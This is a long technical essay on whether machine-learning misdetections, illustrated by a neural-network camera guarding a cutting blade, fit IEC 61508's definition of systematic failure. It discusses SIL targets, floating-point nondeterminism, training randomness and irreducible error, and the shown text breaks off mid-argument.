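# Whether Machine-Learning Failures Are Systematic Faults under IEC 61508, and What Follows for Safety Certification

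## IEC 61508 and its two kinds of failure

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of a machine's or plant's overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began issuing the first edition in 1998 and issued the second, which is still current, in 2010. Industry committees have based their own standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. IEC lists a revised Part 2 as in development, with voting scheduled to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a web page from an industry body that takes part in the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

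IEC 61508 divides the failures of a safety system into two classes, random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times, and engineers assign them a rate. All other failures, from a wrong specification to a software bug, are systematic, and engineers try to prevent them through disciplined design. Machine learning fits this scheme badly because a trained network can misread an image even when no part has broken and no programmer has made an identifiable mistake.

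### Safety functions and the SIL scale

Part 4 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the basic terms. The "equipment under control" is the machine, plant or vehicle that could hurt someone. A safety function puts or keeps that equipment in a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds, so a valve that closes in 20 seconds has failed.

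Functional safety is only one way to reduce risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, places it second in an order of priority. Designers should first try to make the equipment inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, including safety functions, and only then rely on information for users.

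The standard grades how dependable a safety function must be using four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level has a numerical target. For a function needed no more than once a year, the target limits the average probability that it fails dangerously on demand. For a function needed more often or continuously, the target limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

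| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

There is no SIL 0, so a function that fails dangerously more than once in ten demands does not qualify as a safety function. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, the table's lower limit for SIL 4 is a cap on the reliability anyone may claim, although read literally it seems to require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands. IEC justifies the cap as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. In the hourly figures, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one failure in ten million hours, or more than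 1,100 years of continuous operation.

A SIL also involves more than a maximum probability of dangerous failure. A message in *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, reports a count of 381 requirements behind the SILs in the first edition, sorted into five domains: maximum probability of dangerous failure, project development, hardware fault tolerance, avoidance of systematic errors in hardware, and avoidance of systematic errors in software.

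### A camera that stops a machine

For example, a camera might be mounted over a cutting machine, with a neural network that scores each frame for the presence of a person near the blade. When the score passes a threshold, a relay cuts the power to the drive. The safety function is to stop the blade before anyone can reach it. People approach such a machine many times a day, so the hourly scale applies. At ten approaches an hour, the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows fewer than one missed approach in ten million.

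Training produces the network by adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a collection of examples, in this case pictures that people have labelled as showing a person or not. The resulting numbers are stored in a file, and engineers call them parameters or, in a neural network, mostly weights. Later, during inference, ordinary software called the inference library combines the weights with a new picture to compute the score. The developers freeze the weights before they validate the camera, so it does not learn in use.

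According to ISO/IEC, a model without its parameters resembles a software library or a compiler in that it contains little knowledge about the application. That knowledge is in the parameters, which in a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse or verify.

### What makes a failure systematic

Clause 3.6.6 of Part 4 defines a systematic failure as one that is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or some other relevant factor. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, has the same wording in its entry *systematic failure* (2014), and the 2024 report on AI adopts it unchanged.

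The definition has three parts. There must be a deterministic relation, so that the failure follows whenever the cause operates. There must be a certain cause, which most naturally means a particular one that an engineer could in principle identify. And nothing short of a modification may remove the failure, so that repairing the unit or swapping it for an identical one does not help. (Whether "can only be eliminated" also presupposes that some modification would succeed is a question of its own.)

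Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to the same mailing list, reproduced the definition with IEC's notes. According to the notes, maintenance without modification will usually not remove the cause, and an engineer can induce the failure by simulating its cause. Their examples of causes are all human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of hardware, or in the design and implementation of software. The class therefore covers much more than programming errors. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by an Analog Devices engineer, lists a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needed a 5-volt one, and circuit-board tracks too thin for their current. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides include a gas detector whose cover the installers forgot to remove.

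A random hardware failure, by contrast, occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. Here "random" means, in Ladkin's words, "that your kit breaks," not what it usually means in probability theory. Nobody can say when a given unit will break, but when equipment has many components, each degrading in its own way, engineers can predict its failure rate with reasonable accuracy. According to IEC's notes, they cannot do this for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

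Under IEC 61508, every failure in a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. Only hardware can fail randomly in this sense, so all software failures are systematic.

Other bodies define systematic failure differently. In ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability for the oil and gas industry, a systematic failure is one that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use, and the point about modification appears only in a note. Definitions differ even within the IEC. Ladkin found that the dependability part of the IEC's vocabulary contains a definition that conflicts with IEC 61508, and he attributed this to a different committee having written that part, with almost no members in common.

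### Fault and failure

IEC 61508 defines "systematic failure", but engineers speak at least as often of "systematic faults", as does the IEC itself in the introduction to Part 4. A failure is an event in which a component stops performing its function or performs it wrongly. A fault is an abnormal condition that may lead to a failure, and it can remain in a product for years.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain the link with a diagram adapted from ISO/TR 12489. A fault already exists in the item; with some probability *p* a condition arises that can trigger it; and then the item fails. Somebody's mistake put the fault there, often long before, but the mistake alone does not make the item fail. It also follows that a system can be free of systematic faults under one set of conditions and have them under another. (The slides give an older vocabulary definition as well, on which a fault is the state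 an item enters once it has failed. That sense suits a broken valve better than a dormant design error.)

In the camera example, the failure occurs when a worker reaches toward the blade and the drive keeps running. The fault, if there is one, was already present when the camera left the factory. Asking whether machine-learning failures are systematic faults therefore raises two questions: whether missing the worker is a systematic failure, and whether the product contains a condition that counts as a fault. The second is arguably harder to answer, because a network that runs exactly as its developers built it is not obviously abnormal.

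### Why the label matters

Random hardware failures go into a calculation. Take a shutdown valve that nobody operates between tests, and suppose that it breaks down unnoticed at a constant rate λ. If technicians test it every τ hours and repair what they find, the chance that it is already dead *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs from zero to λτ and drops back to zero at the next test, in a saw-tooth pattern. Its average is

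PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

where PFDavg is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), this comes to about 0.0044, inside the SIL 2 band. To get the same valve below 0.001 and into SIL 3, the technicians would have to test it at least every 83 days.

The arithmetic is simpler for the camera, which is in constant use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the image sensor, the processor and the relay fail dangerously at rates of 2, 3 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without redundancy or self-tests, the rates add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is again SIL 2. The sum does not include programming errors or cases where the network misses a worker. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, states the rule for semiconductors, under which manufacturers manage systematic failures through rigorous development processes and leave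 them out of the metrics for random hardware failures.

IEC's reason is that "the probability of occurrence of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified", a view that some specialists in software statistics contest. Instead of estimating this probability, developers use graded lists of techniques. For software, these include semi-formal specification methods, traceability from each safety requirement to design and tests, restricted subsets of programming languages, and several kinds of testing. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says in its glossary entry *Systematic failure* that the procedures become more rigorous as the SIL rises.

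An element built this way has a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. This grades the confidence that the element's protection against systematic failures is good enough for the SIL in question. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called it a "non-numerical quality" and described the omission of probabilities for systematic failure as deliberate and controversial. A developer who has met all the requirements may treat the numerical target for the safety function as achieved, although the calculation leaves out systematic failures.

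The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A second camera protects well against random breakdown, since two sensors seldom fail in the same hour. It may not protect against a systematic failure at all, because two cameras with the same model weights and much the same view will probably miss the same worker. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a systematic failure copied into several channels becomes a common cause failure, which defeats redundancy by disabling the channels together.

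If the missed worker is classed as a systematic failure, it is left out of the calculated failure rate, and safety depends on development techniques making such misses rare enough. But IEC designed those techniques for software that people write from a specification. ISO/IEC observe that machine-learning development depends less on specifications and more on data, and their report extends the catalogue of techniques for that reason. If the techniques do not work on trained networks, the risk of such misses has been neither counted nor controlled.

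### Three test cases

Suppose radiation flips one bit in the memory that holds the weights. The network now computes with a wrong number and misses a worker it would otherwise have detected. Engineers treat this as a random hardware failure. Texas Instruments (2020) instructs its customers to include such "soft errors" in the estimated failure rate of a chip. This makes sense because nobody can predict when a bit will flip, the rate of flips can be measured, and reloading the weights from a good copy corrects the error without any change to the design.

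The standard's wording fits bit flips less neatly. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected in reply to Ladkin that stray photons hitting a memory bit are physically random but would hardly be called degradation. The criticism is fair, though "systematic", the only other label, would fit worse. If electromagnetic interference or crosstalk between wires causes the flip, however, Texas Instruments class the error as systematic because good design practice can control such causes. None of this is specific to machine learning. Hardware that runs AI can fail randomly like any other hardware, and ISO/IEC cite research in which deep neural networks showed little vulnerability to soft errors.

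In the second case, the memory is intact but the inference library contains a coding error. For pictures of one particular width, for example, the code skips the last few columns of pixels, so the network never processes the part of the picture that shows a worker approaching from that side. Every camera with this version of the library will fail every time it takes such a picture. An engineer can reproduce the failure on a bench and trace it to a line of code. Correcting that line fixes all the cameras, whereas an identical replacement camera would fail in the same way. The failure meets all three parts of the definition, and nobody disputes that it is systematic. The established techniques also suit this case. ISO/IEC give the C++ libraries underneath a neural network as an example of elements that engineers can review systematically under Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software.

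In the remaining case, no component malfunctions. The memory holds the weights that training produced, and the library computes correctly. But when a worker in a dark raincoat kneels beside the machine, the score stays below the threshold, so the blade keeps turning.

IEC 61508 classifies every failure as either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. No hardware has degraded, so the miss is systematic. This inference is valid, but because it proceeds by elimination, it does not establish that the miss fits the definition of a systematic failure, let alone that the standard's remedies for systematic failures will work.

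Each part of the definition is difficult to apply directly. The same frame will presumably produce the same miss, yet a frame taken a tenth of a second later may not. The cause could be a gap in the training pictures, the structure of the network, the choice of threshold, or a mixture of these that nobody can separate. Retraining with more pictures of kneeling workers may well help the model detect this worker, but ISO/IEC warn that data added to address one risk also affects what the model has learned about other risks.

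Under IEC 61508, a component fails when it operates in any way other than as required, so someone must specify what the camera is required to do. ISO/IEC discuss a system meant to detect every pedestrian on the road. That goal is easy to state, but it is hard to define all the cases clearly, for example a person in a wheelchair. ISO/IEC contrast this goal with standards such as IEC 61496, which covers protective sensing equipment and breaks person detection down into requirements an engineer can check, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a specified tolerance.

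If the camera is required to stop for every person, it failed when it missed the kneeling worker. If it is required to stop only for objects above a certain size and contrast, the worker may fall outside that requirement. In that case the camera met its specification, and the mistake lies in the safety requirements, which the IEC lists among the causes of systematic failure. The standard would class the failure as systematic either way, but where the fault lies and who would have to correct it depend on the requirement.

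### Disputes over ordinary components

Engineers argue about this boundary even in systems without neural networks. In *All failures are systematic*, a column in the trade magazine *Hydrocarbon Processing*, Goble described a debate that had gone on for many years.

One side suspects that no failure is really random. The blog post from Analog Devices makes this argument about microchips. An engineer who examines a chip that failed in service may find that a wider track or denser metal at that spot would have prevented the failure, which sounds like a design weakness. The post's other example resembles the camera over the cutting machine. A 3D camera measures distance with random noise that has a standard deviation of 10 mm. Safety standards require a margin of five standard deviations, here 50 mm, and very occasionally the noise will exceed even that. Such errors are random, and engineers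 can calculate their frequency. Yet a different design choice, a sensor with half the noise, would have eliminated the problem.

The chip argument shows only that some modification would have prevented the breakdown. A systematic failure is one that *only* a modification can eliminate, and technicians can restore the function by replacing a worn-out chip with an identical one. The noise example is less vulnerable to this objection, because an identical replacement sensor is just as noisy. The post concludes that the boundary may be unclear but that the question is perhaps academic, since IEC 61508 has measures for both kinds of failure.

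People who analyse failure records are more concerned. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* traces the problem to the standards committee, whose members assumed that a change in design or procedure would fix a systematic failure permanently, and so decided to count only random failures in the probability analysis. When exida reviewed companies' own failure studies, it found that analysts interpreted the two definitions in completely different ways. Some classified most failures as systematic, which took them out of the failure rate and made the equipment look safer than it was. Goble, who works at exida, argues that the rate should include every real failure until manufacturers have processes that prevent all defects.

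Manufacturers mostly report random hardware failures from a product's useful life, while users also experience wear-out and systematic failures, some of which recur because nobody has properly corrected them. Lundteigen and Rausand report that failure rates in operation are therefore often higher than manufacturers suggest. Unlike IEC 61508, ISO/TR 12489 classifies some human errors, such as a slip in a routine operation, as random failures.

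exida's working rule, set out in exida's *All Systematic Failures are Random* (2016), is to count every field failure until new records show that a change has been effective in eliminating that type. For the camera this would mean that the kneeling worker stays in the count after the developers retrain the network, until experience with the new weights shows that such misses have stopped.

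## Whether a machine-learning failure is tied deterministically to a cause

So far the missed worker in the raincoat counts as a systematic failure only by elimination, because no hardware has degraded. A more direct argument starts from what a fixed model is:

1. With its weights frozen, the network computes a function. The score *s* = *f*(*x*; θ) depends only on the picture *x* and the weights θ, and the relay cuts the power when *s* passes the threshold.
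2. A function returns the same value for the same argument. If the network misses a worker in one picture, it will miss the worker again whenever the camera delivers that picture.
3. The developers obtained θ by running a training procedure on data, and somebody then chose where to install the camera. A wrong score must therefore come from the learning process, the data or the environment.
4. So the failure is related in a deterministic way to a certain cause.

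If the argument works, the miss meets two parts of the IEC 61508 definition: the deterministic relation and the certain cause. Whether a modification can remove the failure is a separate question.

### An exchange between safety engineers

Engineers on the System Safety mailing list argued about this briefly in December 2019, after Ladkin posted a link to a taxonomy of machine-learning failures. In the resulting thread, *Failure Modes in ML*, Jones (2019) replied that learned models "are essentially programs" and that programs do not always behave as people expect. On that view, machine-learning failures are systematic, because IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic.

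Hunter (2019) thought it "a bit too early" to classify machine-learning failures as software or systematic failures. He accepted that, like systematic failures, they are deterministically related to a cause, which he identified as the learning process, the environment and the data. His doubts were about whether a modification could eliminate the failure, and about systems that keep learning after validation.

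Ladkin (2019) answered the same day: "Are you so sure it is deterministic?" Neural networks perform trillions of calculations with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and he doubted that "we can determine the effect of rounding errors." Hunter did not address this point in a last message three days later, which was mostly about government rules for automated vehicles.

Ladkin asks whether the input determines the output, but his reason for asking does not quite match the question. His reason is that people cannot work out how far rounding has shifted the output. A calculation can have exactly one possible result even if nobody can estimate its rounding error, so he could be right about rounding and the answer to his question could still be yes.

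A survey of machine learning in medicine takes another route. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, note that IEC 61508 generally assumes software faults to be systematic, which would make all faults of a medical machine-learning system systematic too. They add that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. They do class biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, on the ground that both result from an imperfect design process, as software bugs do. This reasoning depends on where an error came from and makes no use of determinism, so Ladkin's objection would not affect it. (The survey also applies the standard's definition of a systematic *failure* to the term "systematic fault". A biased dataset might be a fault, or the origin of one, but the failure is the wrong diagnosis.)

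### Rounding and parallel hardware

A processor rounds by fixed rules, so rounding does not by itself make a calculation random. Adding the same two numbers gives the same answer every time. But when a sum has more than two numbers, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

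Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums, and a graphics processor splits each sum into portions that it computes in parallel. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on one device typically agree exactly, but two types of chip may use routines that add the numbers in different orders, so their results can differ. Runs on one device can also differ, because some parallel operations add each partial result as soon as it is ready, and the timing varies.

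On shared servers, results can also vary with how busy the server is. These servers process requests in batches, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of the additions often depends on the size of the batch. A language model can therefore give different answers to the same question even when all deliberate randomness is switched off, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out. *DiFR* also cites work showing that engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by using routines whose results do not depend on the batch. A camera that processes one frame at a time on one chip avoids most of the problem.

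Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested small devices more like the one in the camera. They ran an image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three different processor designs. With the standard routines, all four computers produced bit-identical outputs for 1,000 test images. The researchers then changed only the calculation library on one computer. Its outputs differed from the earlier ones on all 1,000 images, agreeing on average in the first 15 of 23 binary digits, but none of the predicted labels changed.

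They also converted the network to 8-bit integers. Integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow, and the converted network's outputs were identical on every computer and with both libraries. The conversion changed the label on 27 of the 1,000 images, mostly ones the original network had classified with low confidence. Integers don't guarantee identical outputs on every chip, because some Intel-type processors clip large intermediate sums, which makes the result depend on the order of addition.

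Finding no changed labels in 1,000 images shows that the true proportion is probably below about three in a thousand. That is reassuring for most purposes, but the failure limits in the SIL table are much lower. For a rough estimate with invented figures, suppose that one in a thousand pictures of workers scores within 0.01 of the camera's threshold, and that a change of library shifts scores by 0.00003, about the size of the average disagreement above. If the scores near the threshold are evenly spread, the shift will move one or two pictures in a million across it. A worker's approach lasts for many frames, so one changed frame need not mean a missed approach. Still, the effect is not obviously negligible, because under SIL 2 this camera must miss fewer than one approach in ten million.

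Rounding changes the result only for pictures whose score was already close to the threshold, and the weights and the picture determine how close the score was. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra mention earlier research in which images constructed to be borderline received different labels on different processors.

The first premise therefore needs amending. The score *s* depends on the picture *x*, the weights θ and the configuration *c* (the chip, the library and their settings), so *s* = *f*(*x*; θ, *c*). Developers who want a deterministic camera have to fix *c* as well as θ, and check that *c* stays fixed. In one trial, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular library, but the software used a different one without giving an error message. They discovered this only from the logs.

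### Deliberate randomness

Some systems are random by design. A language model usually draws each word at random, using probabilities its network has calculated. If an ordinary software generator supplies the random numbers, an engineer who knows its starting value, called the seed, can in principle repeat the draw. In practice the seed may not be enough. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) discusses image generators whose output on graphics processors also depends on the batch.

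If the random numbers come from a physical noise source, the second premise is false. Given the same picture, the detector would sometimes stop the blade and sometimes not. IEC 61508 would presumably still classify these failures as systematic, because no hardware has degraded, but they would lack the deterministic relation that its definition requires. This is the clearest conflict between the standard's two-way division and its definition. It is easy to avoid, since a person detector does not need to draw its answers at random.

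### Randomness in training

Chance plays a much larger part in training. Developers normally start from random weights and present the pictures in random order. Many also use dropout, which disables randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and describes this as one of the two main differences from classical software.

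Developers can make training repeatable, with effort. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training robot controllers in simulation, reports that five training runs with the same seed produced exactly the same parameters. Five runs with different seeds gave final scores that varied by about 7%. A fixed seed may not be enough on graphics processors, because parallel operations can finish in a different order on each run. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) gives this as a reason why accuracy varied over 80 training runs of one image classifier, with a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

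Such small differences matter because training amplifies them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, altered one slightly, and finished training both on the same pictures in the same order. Then they measured how much the error rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A marked rise means that the copies reached separate solutions. Altering a single weight was enough to cause this early in training, but not later. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, though not immune.

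*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect from a disturbance of 10⁻⁷ early in training, which is about the size of one rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. So Ladkin's worry about rounding is much better founded for training than for inference, because every later training step builds on the error. During inference, a rounding error passes through the network only once and usually does not change the final decision.

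Retraining a model with a different random seed barely changes its average score. *Order Matters* (2026) reports on four object detectors, each trained with three seeds. They scored around 50 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 across seeds.

Answers to individual pictures vary much more between networks than overall accuracy does. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, with 100 networks for each source of randomness. Accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Yet up to half of the test pictures received different answers from at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy. This share can be high even if each network rarely departs from the usual answer, because a picture counts when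 just one network in 100 differs. If each network had an independent 1% chance of departing from the usual answer, at least one would do so on 63% of the pictures.

Comparing two models at a time is more informative. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, cite a result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. The result assumes that the models are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a person is present, it has a simple consequence. Let *e* be the error rate of each model and *b* the share of pictures that both get wrong. The models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which happens on a share 2(*e* − *b*) of the pictures. Setting this equal to *e* gives

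*b* = *e* / 2

So if the developers had trained the camera's network again with a different random seed, it would no longer make about half of its present errors, but it would make about as many new ones. This is an average and may not hold for rare and dangerous situations.

Randomness in training does not make the finished camera any less deterministic, because its weights are fixed before it leaves the factory. Similarly, a programmer who wrote the inference library a second time would make different mistakes, but software bugs are not considered random failures for that reason. Delseny and colleagues' contrast concerns how systems are produced, and their white paper considers only models that finish learning before they enter service.

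Randomness in training weakens the third premise, however. The weights and configuration determine whether the camera misses the worker in a given picture, but the training data do not, because the same data with another seed might have produced a network that detects him. If the supposed cause is a gap in the data, its relation to the failure is therefore probabilistic.

### Inputs that never repeat

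The second premise concerns receiving the same image twice, but a real camera almost never produces two identical images. Even if nothing in the scene moves, sensor noise changes some pixels from frame to frame. ISO/IEC warn that noise already present in the input can noticeably shift a model's output.

An investigator with a recording can replay the stored frame and reproduce the same missed detection as often as she likes, which fits IEC's note that an engineer can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. ISO/IEC mention that recording and reproducing short-lived inputs can help in analysing incidents. But if she instead asks a colleague to kneel beside the machine in a dark raincoat, the network may miss him in 30 frames out of 100. The failure is certain when the exact pixels are repeated, but from a description of the scene an engineer can state only how often it occurs.

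An engineer can describe in a sentence what triggers the coding error that skips the last columns of a picture, and the error occurs whenever that condition holds. For the network, however, the only complete description of the triggering condition is the function it computes, with its millions of weights.

Conventional software can also fail erratically. For example, a program may fail only when two signals arrive within a few microseconds of each other. The failure looks random to the operator, who cannot control the timing, but it is still systematic. Failing to detect the worker can therefore also be a systematic failure, even though the physical input varies.

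ISO/IEC remark that AI models are often deterministic although their output seems probabilistic. They connect this with complex environments, which have so many possible states that nobody can ensure an appropriate response to each. The remark depends on the distinction between a deterministic system and a predictable one. A system is deterministic if its state and input allow only one output, and predictable if somebody can say in advance what it will do. The camera is both for a single recorded frame, because an engineer can run the network and look at the score. It is deterministic but not predictable for the frames it will record next year, because nobody has those frames or knows how to work out the score from a description such as "kneeling, dark coat, poor light" without running the network.

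Ladkin's remark about rounding errors is best understood as a reasonable point about predictability, but it gives no reason to exclude machine-learning failures from the systematic class. The IEC itself says that systematic failures are hard to predict, and the class is meant to include failures that are fully determined but that nobody foresaw. The deterministic relation therefore holds for a fixed model if its developers also fix the configuration and do not deliberately add randomness, and if the "cause" includes the exact input.

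### Finding a certain cause

Hunter's list of the learning process, the environment and the data is hard to dispute, but it includes almost everything that went into making the camera, so citing it is a little like attributing a bug to "the programming". If "a certain cause" means a particular cause an engineer could identify, someone has to narrow the list.

Researchers can sometimes trace a machine-learning failure to a cause. In one case collected by Petersen and colleagues, surgeons' skin markings influenced a system for recognising melanoma. Another system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. In both cases, the researchers found a definite feature that the model should not have relied on. These causes explain a pattern of behaviour over many images, but it is harder to explain a single wrong answer.

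A standard scheme in learning theory shows why. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in any learned model. Let *f* be the correct function, *h*\* the closest function to it that this type of network can represent, *ĥ* the best function obtainable from the training data, and *h*′ the function that training actually found. For any single picture *x*, the total error splits into three parts:

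*f*(*x*) − *h*′(*x*) = [*f*(*x*) − *h*\*(*x*)] + [*h*\*(*x*) − *ĥ*(*x*)] + [*ĥ*(*x*) − *h*′(*x*)]

The first bracket is the error due to the network's structure, the second is the error due to the data, and the third is the error due to the training procedure. The equation is true, but it does not help the developers find out why the network missed the worker. They have *h*′, and they know the correct answer for this picture because a person can see the worker. They do not have *h*\* or *ĥ*, and for a large network they have no practical way to compute them. There may not be a single best *ĥ*, since many networks can fit the data equally well and disagree about this picture.

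Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. For the missed worker, this means estimating whether the network would still have failed without a given picture in its training data. The direct test is to remove the picture and retrain the network, but doing this for every picture in a large collection takes far too much computation, so practical methods rely on estimates. Randomness in training complicates even the direct test, since a different random seed, rather than the picture's removal, might have changed the result.

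The remedy is to compare groups of training runs. In an invented example, the developers train 50 networks on the original data, and 20 of them miss the worker. They then add 500 pictures of kneeling people and train 50 more, of which 5 miss him. This is good evidence that the gap in the data mattered, since it raised the chance of a miss from 10% to 40%. But the result applies to the training recipe, and the particular network in the camera might have missed the worker even with the extra pictures. Assuming that the extra pictures never turn a correct detection into a miss, the gap caused three in four of the misses among networks trained on the original data, but nobody can tell whether the camera's miss is one of them.

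Similar experiments can separate the effect of the data from the effect of chance. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) distinguishes studies that keep the data fixed and vary the seed or the hardware from studies that draw a new sample of data for each training run. It cites a method for clinical models in which researchers retrain on 1,000 resampled versions of the original data and measure how much each patient's estimated risk changes.

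*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) notes that it is often trivial to construct a model that performs almost identically to another except on one individual. If one such model detected the worker and the other missed them, the difference would not show up in any overall test score.

Examining the network from the inside has not settled such questions either. Attribution maps mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to an output. Apicella and colleagues compared these maps for networks that gave the same answer to the same picture and found that the networks often relied on different features. They caution that different maps do not prove different internal mechanisms. They also note that different mapping methods can give different results for the same network and picture, so an investigator's explanation of why the camera missed the worker may depend on the method she chose.

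In conventional safety software, traceability is supposed to let an investigator follow the links from the design and tests back to the requirements after a failure. ISO/IEC observe that in machine learning the selection of training data replaces the formal specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour to. If developers include some pictures to reduce one risk, the influence of those pictures on the trained model is uncertain, and nobody can test it separately.

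The experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues come closest to a usable method. For each combination of medical dataset and network type, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. The models also consistently misclassified some images.

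An investigator could apply the same test to the camera by retraining its network 50 times from different starting weights. If all 50 networks miss the kneeling worker, the starting weights are probably not the cause, and she should look at what the networks have in common, such as the pictures, the labels or the type of network. She then has a fair chance of finding something that deserves to be called a certain cause. If only 20 miss him, she has in a sense already found the cause, because only the starting weights differ between the networks that fail and those that succeed. But random starting weights contain no mistake to correct, and different ones would probably lead to misses elsewhere.

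## Whether a design change can eliminate the failure

Even if a certain cause were found, the failure would still have to meet one more condition in the IEC 61508 definition, that it "can only be eliminated by a modification". Hunter doubted that machine-learning failures meet this condition, and Ladkin's reply did not address this doubt.

The argument against classifying machine-learning failures as systematic is that, unlike programming errors, they cannot be eliminated by a design change. Once a programmer has corrected the line of code that skips the last columns of a picture, no camera with the corrected library will fail in that way again. When the network misses a kneeling worker, the developers have no such line to correct. They can retrain the network, but retraining only makes errors rarer or moves them to other pictures. If no modification eliminates the failure, it does not meet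 the definition of a systematic failure.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue similarly in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. They point out that such a component can give wrong outputs even if engineers follow a reliable process throughout its design and implementation. They infer that its development cannot directly meet the requirements of the functional safety standards.

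### Why retraining leaves errors behind

Some pictures do not contain the answer. In poor light, a kneeling worker and a heap of tarpaulin can produce the same pixels, and a network that computes a function has to treat them alike. Suppose that 1,000 such pictures show a worker and 9,000 show tarpaulin. A network that ignores the shape misses 1,000 workers, and one that reacts to it stops the blade 9,000 times for nothing. In general, if η(*x*) is the probability that picture *x* shows a person, no detector can have a lower error rate than

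E[min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*))]

where E stands for the average over all pictures. This is the irreducible error, or Bayes error, and for the 10,000 ambiguous pictures it is 10%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, describe trained classifiers as approximations to the function that attains this minimum.

The formula gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, but only a missed worker is dangerous. A camera that cuts the power at every doubtful shape misses nobody in these pictures. The overlap therefore forces a trade between missed workers and needless stops, and how far the developers can reduce the misses depends on how many needless stops the factory will tolerate. The minimum error also holds only for a given kind of input. No change to the network removes it, but adding a lamp or a thermal sensor might, because the worker and the tarpaulin would no longer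 look the same.

Rare situations cause a different problem. "What is not in the data cannot be learned," in the words of ISO/IEC. That is a little too strong, since a network can detect a person in a coat it has never seen, but developers cannot count on it. If a kind of situation makes up a share *p* of all approaches, the chance that it is absent from *n* independently collected examples is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

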